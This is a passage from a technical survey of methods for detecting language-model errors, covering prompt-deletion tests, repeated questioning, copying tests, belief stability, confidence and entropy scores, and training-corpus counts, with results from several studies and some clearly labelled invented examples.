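Wording also affects whether a model uses information about its own reliability. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, gave Llama 3.2 3B outside estimates of how likely its answers to 500 mathematics problems were to be right. When the estimates averaged 25% and the prompt commanded the model to report them, the tuned version reported 25% on average. When the prompt instead asked conversationally how confident it was, it reported 65% on average, and the confidence it reported was almost unrelated to the estimates.

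Cataneo blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the results do not establish this because they include no figures for the base model with the conversational question. The base model also ignored the estimate under another wording, reporting 90% when the estimate averaged 27%. The command may test only whether a model can copy a number. The experiment still shows that one small model can use a low estimate under one wording and disregard it under another.

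### Comparing resistance fairly

A threshold set on one model can fail on another. With the original wording about capitals, Ministral-3 Instruct 3B kept the stored answer for 59–97% of prompts across the ten groups of countries, and Qwen3-8B for 9–45%. A rule that treated resistance above 50% as a warning would flag every group for Ministral and none for Qwen, even though both models showed the frequency effect and models of their size correctly named at least 85% of the capitals when nothing contradicted the stored answer.

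One reply is that researchers can remove much of this variation through test design. If every question uses the same wording, a shift that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. Averaging over several wordings, or grading an answer's stability over many challenges, reduces the influence of any single wording. Dierking and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results.

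Some evidence suggests that patterns survive rewording. Sun and colleagues gave Mistral 7B weak, neutral and strong versions of their instructions. When the model had to use its own knowledge, the kinds of passage ranked in the same order by their effect on accuracy under all three versions. But when it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was lower on agreeing passages than on contradicting ones under all three versions, which contradicted the main experiment.

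A fixed wording doesn't help if it pushes nearly every answer the same way. Qwen3-14B almost never kept a stored capital in the question-and-answer format, so its answers could not be ranked using that wording. Averaging over wordings doesn't remove the effects of post-training either. In Ministral-3 Instruct, post-training raised resistance by 41 points for capitals but only 7 for athletes' sports. Even within one model and one wording, a difference in resistance between two kinds of fact may therefore reflect post-training more than how well the model learned those facts.

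## Tests that use resistance or insensitivity to spot errors

Researchers have built several error detectors that change a prompt and measure the effect on the answer. Depending on the kind of change they make, they treat either a changed answer or an unchanged one as suspicious. Most of them need the model's probabilities or hidden states, so a user with only a chat window could not run them.

### Deleting a condition

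If a word matters to a question, deleting it should make the answer less likely. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea to detect the kind of error they later described with the law of knowledge overshadowing. When OLMo included Yoshua Bengio in a list of female AI scientists, the word "female" presumably had little effect on its answer. The detector flags the answer if his name is about as likely without that word.

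The detector runs the model on the full prompt, then once more for each token it deletes. It compares the results through the ratio

r = p(y | x′) / p(y | x),

where x is the full prompt, x′ is the prompt without one token, and y is a likely next token of the answer. Suppose a woman's name has a probability of 0.20 with "female" in the prompt and 0.04 without it. Then r is 0.2, and the word clearly supported the answer. If Bengio's name has a probability of 0.10 with the word and 0.11 without it, r is 1.1, which suggests that the model ignored the word. A correction lowers the score when the word makes some new continuations plausible, since it then had some effect after all. The detector predicts an error when the score passes a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model family.

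A prompt of 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the model, all before it writes an answer.

Zhang and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of warnings that are justified) and recall (the share of errors that get a warning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a dataset called Celebrity, the detector's F1 was 64–74% for three models. These models gave wrong answers 81–86% of the time, so flagging every answer would have scored higher, with an F1 of about 89–93%. Recall would have been 100%, and precision would have equaled the error rate.

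The detector did better where errors were less common. On facts that the researchers themselves had taught three models, its F1 ranged from 42% to 84%. By the same calculation, it beat a constant warning in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but never for Llama 2 7B, which made the most errors. This comparison is rough because the error rates for these facts are relative to how well the models had learned common facts.

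The probabilities contain useful information. When Zhang and colleagues used them to penalise continuations that stayed likely when the ignored condition was removed, Mistral 7B's error rate on Celebrity fell from 80.6% to 65.3%.

Insensitivity to a word in the prompt is a sign of error only if that word should affect the answer, and many words should not. For example, the answer to a request to name "some outstanding female AI scientists" should not depend on "some". The probabilities alone are not enough to determine which words should matter.

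### Deleting a misleading word

A model can also give a word too much weight. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question asking for a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. Both options, Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, fit the label, and the second condition rules out Clapton, yet the model answered "Eric Clapton". The researchers suggest that the label's name is tied so strongly to Clapton in the training text that it outweighs the other condition.

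To measure a phrase's influence, they start from the margin between the two answers,

m(x) = ℓ(chosen answer | x) − ℓ(other answer | x),

where ℓ is the average log probability per token. The effect of a phrase s is then

u = m(x) − m(x without s).

A positive u means the phrase supported the chosen answer. If the margin for Clapton is 0.6 with the label's name and −0.2 without it, u is 0.8, and removing the name changes the model's answer to Stewart.

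A large effect from deleting a phrase does not by itself indicate an error, because right answers also depend on something in the prompt. On the Scientist QA questions of Hu and colleagues, removing a relevant keyword shifted the margin by 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The model's response after the deletion is more useful evidence, since the model should reach the right answer from the remaining text if the phrase was misleading, but become unsure if the phrase was needed to answer the question.

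Tong and colleagues tested this on 91 questions that a model had answered wrongly, each with one phrase that favoured the wrong person and another that favoured the right one. They sampled ten new answers under each condition.

| Phrase removed | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong person | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right person | 15.4% | 83.5% |
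| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Removing a random phrase of the same length as the misleading one left the model's accuracy at 38.0%, almost the same as with no change, so the specific phrase mattered. The first row also shows that the model was already unsure about many of these questions, so the test provides less evidence about errors that a model repeats every time.

They also tested whether frequency in training text can create such a pull, which Hu and colleagues had been unable to check. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models on 40 sentences about each person. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the number of sentences linking a shared fact to one of them ranged from 2 to 28. The more often a fact appeared with one person, the more strongly mentioning it in a question pushed the models towards that person, even though it was true of both. The effect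 was about nine times as large in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2.

The detector applies the deletion test twice:

1. It divides the prompt into two-word phrases and measures the effect of removing each one.
2. It deletes the phrase with the largest effect.
3. It measures the effects again on the shortened prompt.
4. It passes the largest effects from both rounds, along with other measurements, to a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

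A high output from the classifier means that the answer is probably right. The table gives its AUROC for three open models.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist QA, where the model knew both facts | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
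| Athletes, musicians and buildings | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.848 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the classifier only on questions about scientists, so it did not simply memorise facts about particular people. They attribute the weak results in mathematics to errors that may develop over many steps rather than in a single phrase.

Including Scientist QA questions for which Llama lacked a relevant fact lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.910 to 0.794. The detector is therefore better at finding errors in how Llama uses its knowledge than errors caused by missing knowledge. A detector meant to warn of scarce training data would need to be better at finding errors caused by missing knowledge.

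These scores also reflect more than the response to deletion. Of the classifier's 127 inputs, 80 come from the model's hidden states, and some of the others are the probabilities of the two answers before any deletion. Tong and colleagues report that the full detector beat a version without the deletion measurements on Scientist QA. On TriviaQA, they classified only 11% of Llama's errors as caused by distraction from a competing association, compared with 47% on GSM8K, yet the detector did far better on TriviaQA. The rules for classifying errors differed between datasets, but the contrast suggests that much of the high score on TriviaQA came from signals other than the response to deletion.

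The detector also had an advantage on Scientist QA and TriviaQA that a user may lack, because one of the two answers it compared was always right. Without the second answer, the AUROC on Scientist QA fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.76 for Qwen.

The detector requires considerable computation. A 30-word prompt has 15 phrases in the first round and 14 in the second. Each round also includes the unaltered prompt, and both answers are scored every time, so a single question takes 62 scorings. Methods that first select the most promising phrases avoided 36–47% of the deletions for Llama on the four main datasets and lowered the AUROC by at most 0.007. All versions require access to the model's internals, because the detector replaces a phrase's internal representation with an average one.

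### Repeating the question

An answer may also be suspect because it changes too easily. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked models the same question in two ways. They put it 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times in a row in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. For an answer a, the score is

B(a) = P_separate(a) − P_conversation(a),

the difference between its two frequencies. When they asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations but only about 10% of the time in the single conversation. The B-score of 7 was therefore about 0.6.

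A high score identifies a default answer that the model gives less often once it can see its own earlier answers, even though the user has supplied no new information. A score near zero is ambiguous because the answer may be well known, a settled preference, or one of several that the model chooses equally often.

Repeating a factual question is meant to separate known answers, which should stay the same, from guesses, which should change. On easy questions, such as which digit is the only even prime number, the frequency of GPT-4o's most common answer barely changed. On hard questions, such as the fiftieth decimal digit of pi, it fell from about 68% to 39%. However, the test included only nine hard questions, and an error that a model repeats in both settings gets a score near zero. Repetition may also suggest that the user wants a different answer, which would lead the model to change correct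 answers too.

The researchers then used the B-score to decide which answers to accept. They first applied another filter, such as the answer's frequency in separate conversations or the model's stated confidence, and then rejected answers with a high B-score. A decision counted as correct if it accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. On the researchers' own questions, adding the B-score check raised the share of correct decisions by 9.3 percentage points, averaged over eight models and three filters.

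About a third of those questions asked for a random choice and had no right answer. For these, rejecting a choice that the model made too often counted as correct, so the result partly measures bias instead of error. On the hard factual questions, adding the B-score to the filter based on separate answers raised the average share of correct decisions from 57% to 67%. The share rose for five of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for two.

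The gains on standard test sets were smaller. Vo and colleagues give the average as 2.9 points in their summary and 4.8 in their results, while the detailed figures for four models average 3.6. Nearly all of the gain came from improving on stated confidence, which was a poor filter. The B-score added only 0.2 to 0.8 points compared with counting how often the model gave an answer in separate conversations. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised the share of correct decisions, which favours a rule with two thresholds over a rule with one.

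This is one of the few tests that anyone could run in a chat window, but it takes 60 calls per question. The researchers found almost the same average score with 20 calls (ten separate queries and ten turns), but that does not make a single score reliable. If an answer appears half the time in both settings and the turns are independent, the score has a standard error of about 0.22 with 20 calls and 0.13 with 60. The average score for wrong answers to hard questions was only 0.15.

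### Offering an answer to copy

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used copying to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" is epistemic because only one continuation is correct, whereas "Vänern is" has many good continuations. They hypothesized that a model copies a suggested answer when it lacks knowledge and ignores the suggestion when several answers are acceptable.

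The researchers first checked that a network can learn this behaviour. They gave a model with about 100 million parameters questions made only of zeros and ones. The first bit gave the type of question, further bits identified the particular question, and the answer was a single bit. For questions beginning with 0, the researchers drew each answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorise it. For those beginning with 1, they drew a new answer every time. Some training prompts included an earlier copy of the question with its answer.

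After training the model, the researchers chose one question with a fixed answer and one with a random answer, each with two possible answers that the model considered about equally likely. They then put a copy of each question, followed by an answer, before the question itself. When the question had a fixed answer, the model raised the probability of the answer it saw, whether or not that answer was correct. When the answer was random, the model did not change its prediction. Both responses are rational, because one observation fully reveals a fixed answer but gives no information about the next toss of a fair coin.

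The test on real text follows the same steps. The researchers take a prompt, find the model's most likely next tokens, and make a new prompt for each candidate. The new prompt contains the original text followed by the candidate, a marker that starts a new document, and the original text again. They then measure the entropy of the model's next prediction,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. The final score is the lowest entropy over all the candidates. A low score means that at least one suggestion made the model much more certain, which they take as a sign of missing knowledge.

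Real text has no labels for the type of uncertainty, so they used a larger model to supply them. If a small model was unsure of a token and a large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. With LLaMA models, the copying test reached an AUROC of 0.61–0.71, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the small model's original entropy. The test was weakest when the "small" model had 30 billion parameters.

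This is modest evidence for treating a model's suggestibility as a sign of missing knowledge. It agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that texts sway models more easily on invented names than on real ones. But the label is a larger model's confidence, which can be misplaced. The test also covered only tokens on which the small model was unsure and the large model was either nearly certain or similarly unsure, so it does not show whether copying would reveal a confident error.

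The method failed on Pythia models, which copied almost everything regardless of the prompt. Its AUROC on Wikipedia text was 0.53–0.54. The document marker may partly explain this, since removing it lowered LLaMA's score from 0.68 to 0.56.

The test takes fairly little compute, with one extra run per candidate. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.65 with one candidate and 0.68 with 20.

### Counting what a belief withstands

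The copying test uses one suggestion at a time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead count how many other statements leave a belief standing. They borrow the idea from a theory in philosophy on which a stable belief stays probable after one assumes anything else that one does not reject. For a statement P that the model believes, the graded stability is

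γ(P) = (statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (all statements x),

where x runs over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve, and t is a threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold for 880 of 1,000 statements, its stability is 0.88.

The researchers estimate these probabilities by training a classifier on the model's hidden states, not by asking the model. The classifier sorts statements into true, false and neither. Those it labels "true" count as beliefs, and the lowest probability of "true" among them becomes the threshold. The researchers then apply a second classifier to sentences of the form "Given x, P". High stability therefore means that the model's internal representation of P still resembles that of a true statement when P follows many other statements. The scores depend on the estimation method, and an alternative put most of them close to 1.

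They applied it to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. How strongly a model believed a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that were equally probable on their own but differed in stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then expressed doubt three times, with messages such as "I'm not convinced." If u₀ is the probability of the model's first answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, the movement is

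M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

For probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, M is 0.083. M counts the rise from 0.85 to 0.90 as well as the two falls, so it measures fluctuation and not only loss of confidence.

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11 and was entirely below zero in one.

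None of this measures correctness. The classifier can label a false statement as a belief, and Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement that resists all counterevidence would be stable without being reliable. The experiment supports a link between two kinds of stability, but it doesn't show how often a stable answer is right.

It also takes by far the most computation of these tests. Once both classifiers are trained, testing one belief with the researchers' city statements means running the model on roughly 1,100 sentences. Most of these sentences pair unrelated facts, such as the locations of two different cities, so the test mainly measures whether a belief persists alongside irrelevant material.

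### Which changes should change the answer

The two kinds of test are consistent because both check whether an answer changes as much as the evidence warrants. Zhang and colleagues look for answers that stay the same when a decisive detail changes, even though that detail is strong evidence about the right answer. Ahdritz and colleagues look for answers that change too much in response to an unsupported claim, which is weak evidence and should not overturn a well-founded answer.

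Either test alone can mislead, but using both distinguishes a model that follows whatever the prompt contains from one with a rigid default. The first will respond to a decisive detail but also accept a false claim, while the second will resist the false claim but also ignore the detail.

In the question about Clapton and Stewart, for example, a user can reverse the decisive detail by removing the word "not", so that the musician *was* associated with the All-Stars. If exactly one of the two men was, the right answer must change, and the user doesn't need to know which man it was. For the second test, the user restores the original question and adds an opinion without evidence, such as "I think it was Rod Stewart" if the model first answered "Eric Clapton".

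The table shows four invented models. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer it first preferred.

| Model | First answer | Original question | "Not" removed | Opposing opinion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clapton (wrong) | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| B | Clapton (wrong) | 60% | 65% | 20% |
| C | Stewart (right) | 70% | 15% | 25% |
| D | Stewart (right) | 90% | 10% | 85% |

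The share should fall sharply when "not" is removed and stay high when the user adds an opinion. Only Model D passes both tests, and Model B fails both. Model A would look reliable to someone who tested only whether it kept its answer, but it doesn't use the decisive detail. Model C uses the detail and answers correctly, but it changes its answer when the user merely adds an opinion, so the user has reason to check it.

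With ten trials for each version, this test takes 30 calls and requires no access to the model's internals. Asking separately whether each man was associated with the All-Stars would help show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but does not use it.

Some models readily give up right answers when challenged, so a model may change its answer after the user adds an opinion even if the original answer was right. Before treating the change as a warning, the user should check how often the same model abandons answers the user knows are right.

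An answer can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose a model has wrongly stored that Stewart was the one associated with the All-Stars. It will answer "Clapton", switch to "Stewart" when the user removes "not" from the question, and keep "Clapton" when the user offers an unsupported opinion. Its reasoning is sound, but it starts from a false premise. Tong and colleagues attributed 5% of Llama's errors on the full set of Scientist QA questions to wrong knowledge, and 48% of its errors on TriviaQA.

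## Comparison with confidence scores and corpus counts

A reversion test can take dozens of model calls for one answer, and the user has to work out what to change in the prompt. Other signals take less work, so the test is worth running only if it catches errors that they miss. Some come from the model's output, such as its probabilities or how often it repeats an answer. Others come from counting how often a subject appears in training text, which measures scarcity directly instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour.

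### Token probability, agreement and semantic entropy

A model writes an answer one token at a time and computes a probability for each token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks as answers get longer. The usual score is therefore the average log probability over the L tokens of the answer:

score = (1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L).

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6. Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is the same quantity on another scale. Kang and colleagues note in their survey that the score needs only one run of the model, but that the service has to reveal the probabilities.

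This score depends on wording as well as content, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability although they mean the same thing. Asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree is another approach. The entropy formula from the copying test can measure the disagreement, using the share of samples that give each answer instead of token probabilities. With five samples, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if one differs and 0.67 if they split three to two. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Suppose the five samples are "Paris" twice, "It is Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon". Their entropy is 1.33 when each distinct string counts as a separate answer, but grouping them by meaning gives a four-to-one split and lowers it to 0.50. The original version of semantic entropy weights each group by token probabilities, but simple counts work even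 when a service returns only text.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) measured disagreement among five samples on 130 prompts, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models. It was by far the highest, 0.96, on prompts with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. But a program had already reduced each of these replies to "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so anyone able to compute the score would already know which replies were wrong. Semantic entropy showed no advantage, but the paper's version grouped only answers that matched after simple normalisation, which, as the paper acknowledges, makes the two measures practically the same.

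Two other studies help show how much these signals vary with the type of question. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested token probability on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gave three similar models a text containing the information they needed.

| Signal | Runs per question | Type of question | AUROC | Source |
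|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | Trivia | 0.77–0.81 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Token probability | 1 | Common misconceptions | 0.55–0.60 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Token probability | 1 | About a supplied text | 0.59–0.73 | Bakman and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | About a supplied text | 0.65–0.75 | Bakman and colleagues |
| Disagreement | 5 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.66 | Arana and colleagues |
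| Disagreement | 5 | School mathematics | 0.68 | Arana and colleagues |

Token probability is little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones on the misconceptions in the TruthfulQA test set. The answer that people often write to these questions is wrong, so another signal would be most useful here. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79, but they require an open model and answers already labeled right or wrong.

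### Consistent defaults look confident

A model that reverts to its default every time gives the same answer in every sample, often with high probability, so disagreement and semantic entropy are zero whether the default is right or wrong.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created this situation under controlled conditions. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. For each attribute, a person got the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise a value drawn at random. A surname therefore gives no information about birthplace at ρ = 0 and nearly determines it at ρ = 0.9.

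The researchers then asked about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and 2,000 new people, created by changing the first group's middle names. A good detector should separate answers about the first group from answers about the second. They tested perplexity, two measures of entropy, a score based on attention and a classifier on the hidden states. Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same thing happened when they added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. A model has to spread its guesses about a stranger over many cities when surnames carry no information, but a highly informative surname makes one city very likely for strangers and familiar people alike.

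Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. As the pattern grew stronger (higher ρ), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters became worse at telling known people from unknown ones. They refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Nearly all of the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals.

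The experiment is better evidence about missing knowledge than about wrong answers. It counts every answer about a new person as an error, even though a person invented by changing a middle name has no true birthplace. If new people followed the same rule as the people in the training text, a guess based on the surname would be right at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, and high confidence would be justified.

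The paper's mathematical argument has the same feature. It concerns a simplified learner whose inputs fall into two kinds of region. In one kind, the label follows a pattern 99% of the time, and in the other it is a coin toss. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner which fits its training data and still generalises well will make confident predictions throughout the patterned regions, even for inputs it has never seen. No fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will flag these predictions. A learner that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but could not generalise. By construction, the pattern is wrong for only 1% of the patterned inputs, so confidence is a fair guide to those inputs as a whole but fails to identify the exceptions.

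Tests on released models avoid this objection because the right answers are known. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models the short factual questions in a set called SimpleQA, ten times each, and took each model's most common answer. They measured how closely Wikipedia associates the question with that answer by

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

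If 50 articles mention the subject, 100 mention the answer and 10 of these mention both, J is 10/140, or 0.07. The models' stated confidence and their agreement across the ten runs both rose with J, and the paper reports that a higher J made them more confident in wrong answers too. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors were barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the highest J. Ni and colleagues had earlier found a similar link for questions about films and songs, between confidence in wrong answers and the number of documents mentioning both subject and answer.

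One of the errors is a clear case of substitution. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J for "computer scientist" and the Association was 0.0785, about eight times its value for "computer scientist" and the Academy. Adve's own name was only weakly associated with either society, with values of 0.0006 and 0.0002.

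Repeating this question would probably produce the same society again. Substituting other computer scientists' names could be more informative. If the model named the Association for all of them, whatever the year, the user would have reason to think the name had little effect on the answer. A reversion test can expose a default that the model gives every time because it varies the question itself, whereas sampling varies only the random choices the model makes while answering one question.

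### Confident errors from a misleading text

Confidence can also be high when a model abandons its default. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, it answered "Joe Biden". After they added the false claim that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump, and its raw scores for the next token were higher than before.

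To test this more widely, they had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite passages from two question sets so that they supported wrong answers. They sampled 15 answers to each question with and without the rewritten passage, then selected the questions that a model usually got right without it and usually got wrong with it. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the K highest raw scores, a₁ to a_K, for the next token:

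u = K / [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)].

With two scores of 20 and 18, u is 0.05. With scores of 45 and 33, it is 0.025, because higher scores count as more evidence. When the text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, u stayed low or fell in all three models, although one might expect such a conflict to raise it.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources. High confidence is justified when a model correctly reports what a false passage says. The measure also may not detect errors well in general. A detector that combined it with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA.

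Still, in some of the experiment's errors, the model shows little uncertainty and does not revert to its training priors, so neither signal would alert a user.

Bakman and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between reversion and confidence. They asked whether a model's reliance on memory, when it has a text to read, predicts errors. They ran each model once with instructions to look at the text and once with instructions to use its own knowledge. They used the typical difference between the resulting hidden states as a direction from memory toward text, then measured how far along it the model's ordinary answers lay.

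The next table compares reliance on the text with perplexity. The scores are prediction-rejection ratios, which measure how much accuracy improves when a user discards the most suspect answers first. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding all the wrong answers first scores 100. Each cell lists the score for reliance on the text first and the score for perplexity second.

| Model | Scientific papers | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
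|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44, 48 | 39, 51 | −17, 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 61, 51 | 52, 29 | 22, 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43, 43 | 57, 28 | 48, 42 |

Reliance on the text was a better signal than perplexity in four of the nine cases, about equal in one and worse in four. For Llama on stories, it was worse than discarding answers at random. It also had an advantage over perplexity, which needs no marked answers, because the researchers used 256 of them to choose which layer to read it from. Combining it with measures of comprehension and honesty gave steadier results, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78. The text was a genuine source in all these tests, so relying on memory was usually a mistake. If the text were false, relying on memory could instead indicate a correct answer.

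### Counting phrases in the training text

Researchers can look for scarce data directly in the training text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, and two models trained on it that have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They split each question and answer into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens and counted how often each sequence occurred in the collection.

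The counts alone were weak signals. On two sets of general questions, the frequency of the question's phrases had an AUROC of about 0.6. On a third set, where a supplied passage contained the answer, phrase frequency was unrelated to accuracy. Answer frequency was harder to interpret. Less common answers tended to be genuine names, while very frequent ones were often wrong because they were stock phrases.

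Part of the weakness probably comes from averaging the phrase counts. One question in the study asks about the men who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the collection and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times, so the average mostly reflects the more common phrase, although the rarer one may be a better indication of whether the model saw the relevant fact. Exact phrases are also a poor guide to whether a subject is familiar. In one of the sets, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions never occur in the collection, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him".

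Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise wrong answers from token probability, with and without the counts. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On TriviaQA, the counts raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, a harder set of search queries, a simple threshold on token probability reached 64% accuracy, and a classifier with the counts reached 73%. The NQ-Open figures varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 6 to 13 percentage points.

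The larger gain also came partly from a formatting fault. The model sometimes printed "Q:" instead of an answer, and the classifier learned to recognise the frequency of that output. Anyone reading the reply would notice the fault without a count. For scarce facts, a more relevant count is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. This count helped Ni and colleagues rank right answers above wrong ones.

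### Rare names and unseen pairs

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, count names instead of phrases and use the counts to decide when a model should look something up. Their system works in two stages:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the 4-trillion-token training text of OLMo 2. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt.
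2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as pairs of names with a relation. If the two names in a claim never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, the system retrieves documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In one case, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title is rare, so the system retrieved documents, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". Her name and his never occur together in the training text, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. A competing method that relies on the model's own uncertainty assigned low uncertainty to a wrong director.

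The system was tested with OLMo 2 models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on two sets of questions that require several facts. Its share of exactly right answers was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. For the 7-billion-parameter model on one set, accuracy was 20.1% without retrieval, 25.3% with the best competitor and 32.7% with the full system. Removing the first stage lowered the system's accuracy to 30.2%, and removing only the second lowered it to 27.6%.

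These gains reflect the whole system, including its search queries and how often it searches, so they do not directly measure the quality of the warning. On the other question set, the smallest model retrieved documents about 4.5 times per question, while the best competitor retrieved them once. But searching more often is not the whole explanation, because a method that searched after every sentence, nearly seven times per question, did much worse.

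Raising the threshold for calling a name rare from 1,000 to 10 million changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Without retrieval, the smallest model answered 11–13% of questions correctly when the names occurred at most 50 times on average, and 23–30% when they occurred more often. Above 50 occurrences, accuracy did not clearly rise with frequency. This agrees with *LUMOS*, where the models did much worse on subjects that occur only once, but it suggests that corpus counts mainly separate very rare subjects from all the others.

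Few developers publish their training text, so Min and colleagues also used OLMo 2's text as a stand-in for that of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The gains over the best competitor ranged from 2.7 to 14.1 points. They explain this by the overlap between large training collections, most of which draw on the same web pages, books and Wikipedia. That is plausible, but the gains do not prove that the counts match what these models learned, since a relevant document can help a model regardless of what it was trained on.

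The second stage misses many errors. In an evaluation on wrong answers from the smallest model, it detected 52% of the false sentences on one question set and 47% on the other. In most of the missed sentences, the two names occur together but the stated relation is wrong. The error about Sarita Adve would probably pass because Wikipedia articles mention her together with the Association for Computing Machinery. Checking whether the exact claim appears in the training text raised the detection rates to 81% and 77%, but increased the number of searches by 39–51%. Because the evaluation covered only wrong answers, it does not show how many true sentences either test would flag. The exact-claim test probably flags many, since ordinary phrases are often missing even from very large collections.

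Names with several forms cause false alarms too, as when a text uses "NYC" and the claim uses "New York City". The counts also cannot cover anything that happened after the text was collected. Running the system locally takes about 28 terabytes of disk space, but a public service answers such queries in milliseconds.

### What a reversion flag would have to add

Corpus counts test for scarce data more directly than reversion does, and confidence scores take less work to obtain. A reversion test is therefore most likely to help with errors that both methods miss, such as a confident answer that links two names in the wrong way. Its usefulness depends on how often it also flags correct answers.

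The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a reversion flag fires on 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 60 wrong answers and 85 right ones, so

share of flagged answers that are wrong = 60 / (60 + 85) = 41%.

A user who checked only the flagged answers would find 60 errors in 145 checks, an error rate of about 41%, compared with 15% for all answers.

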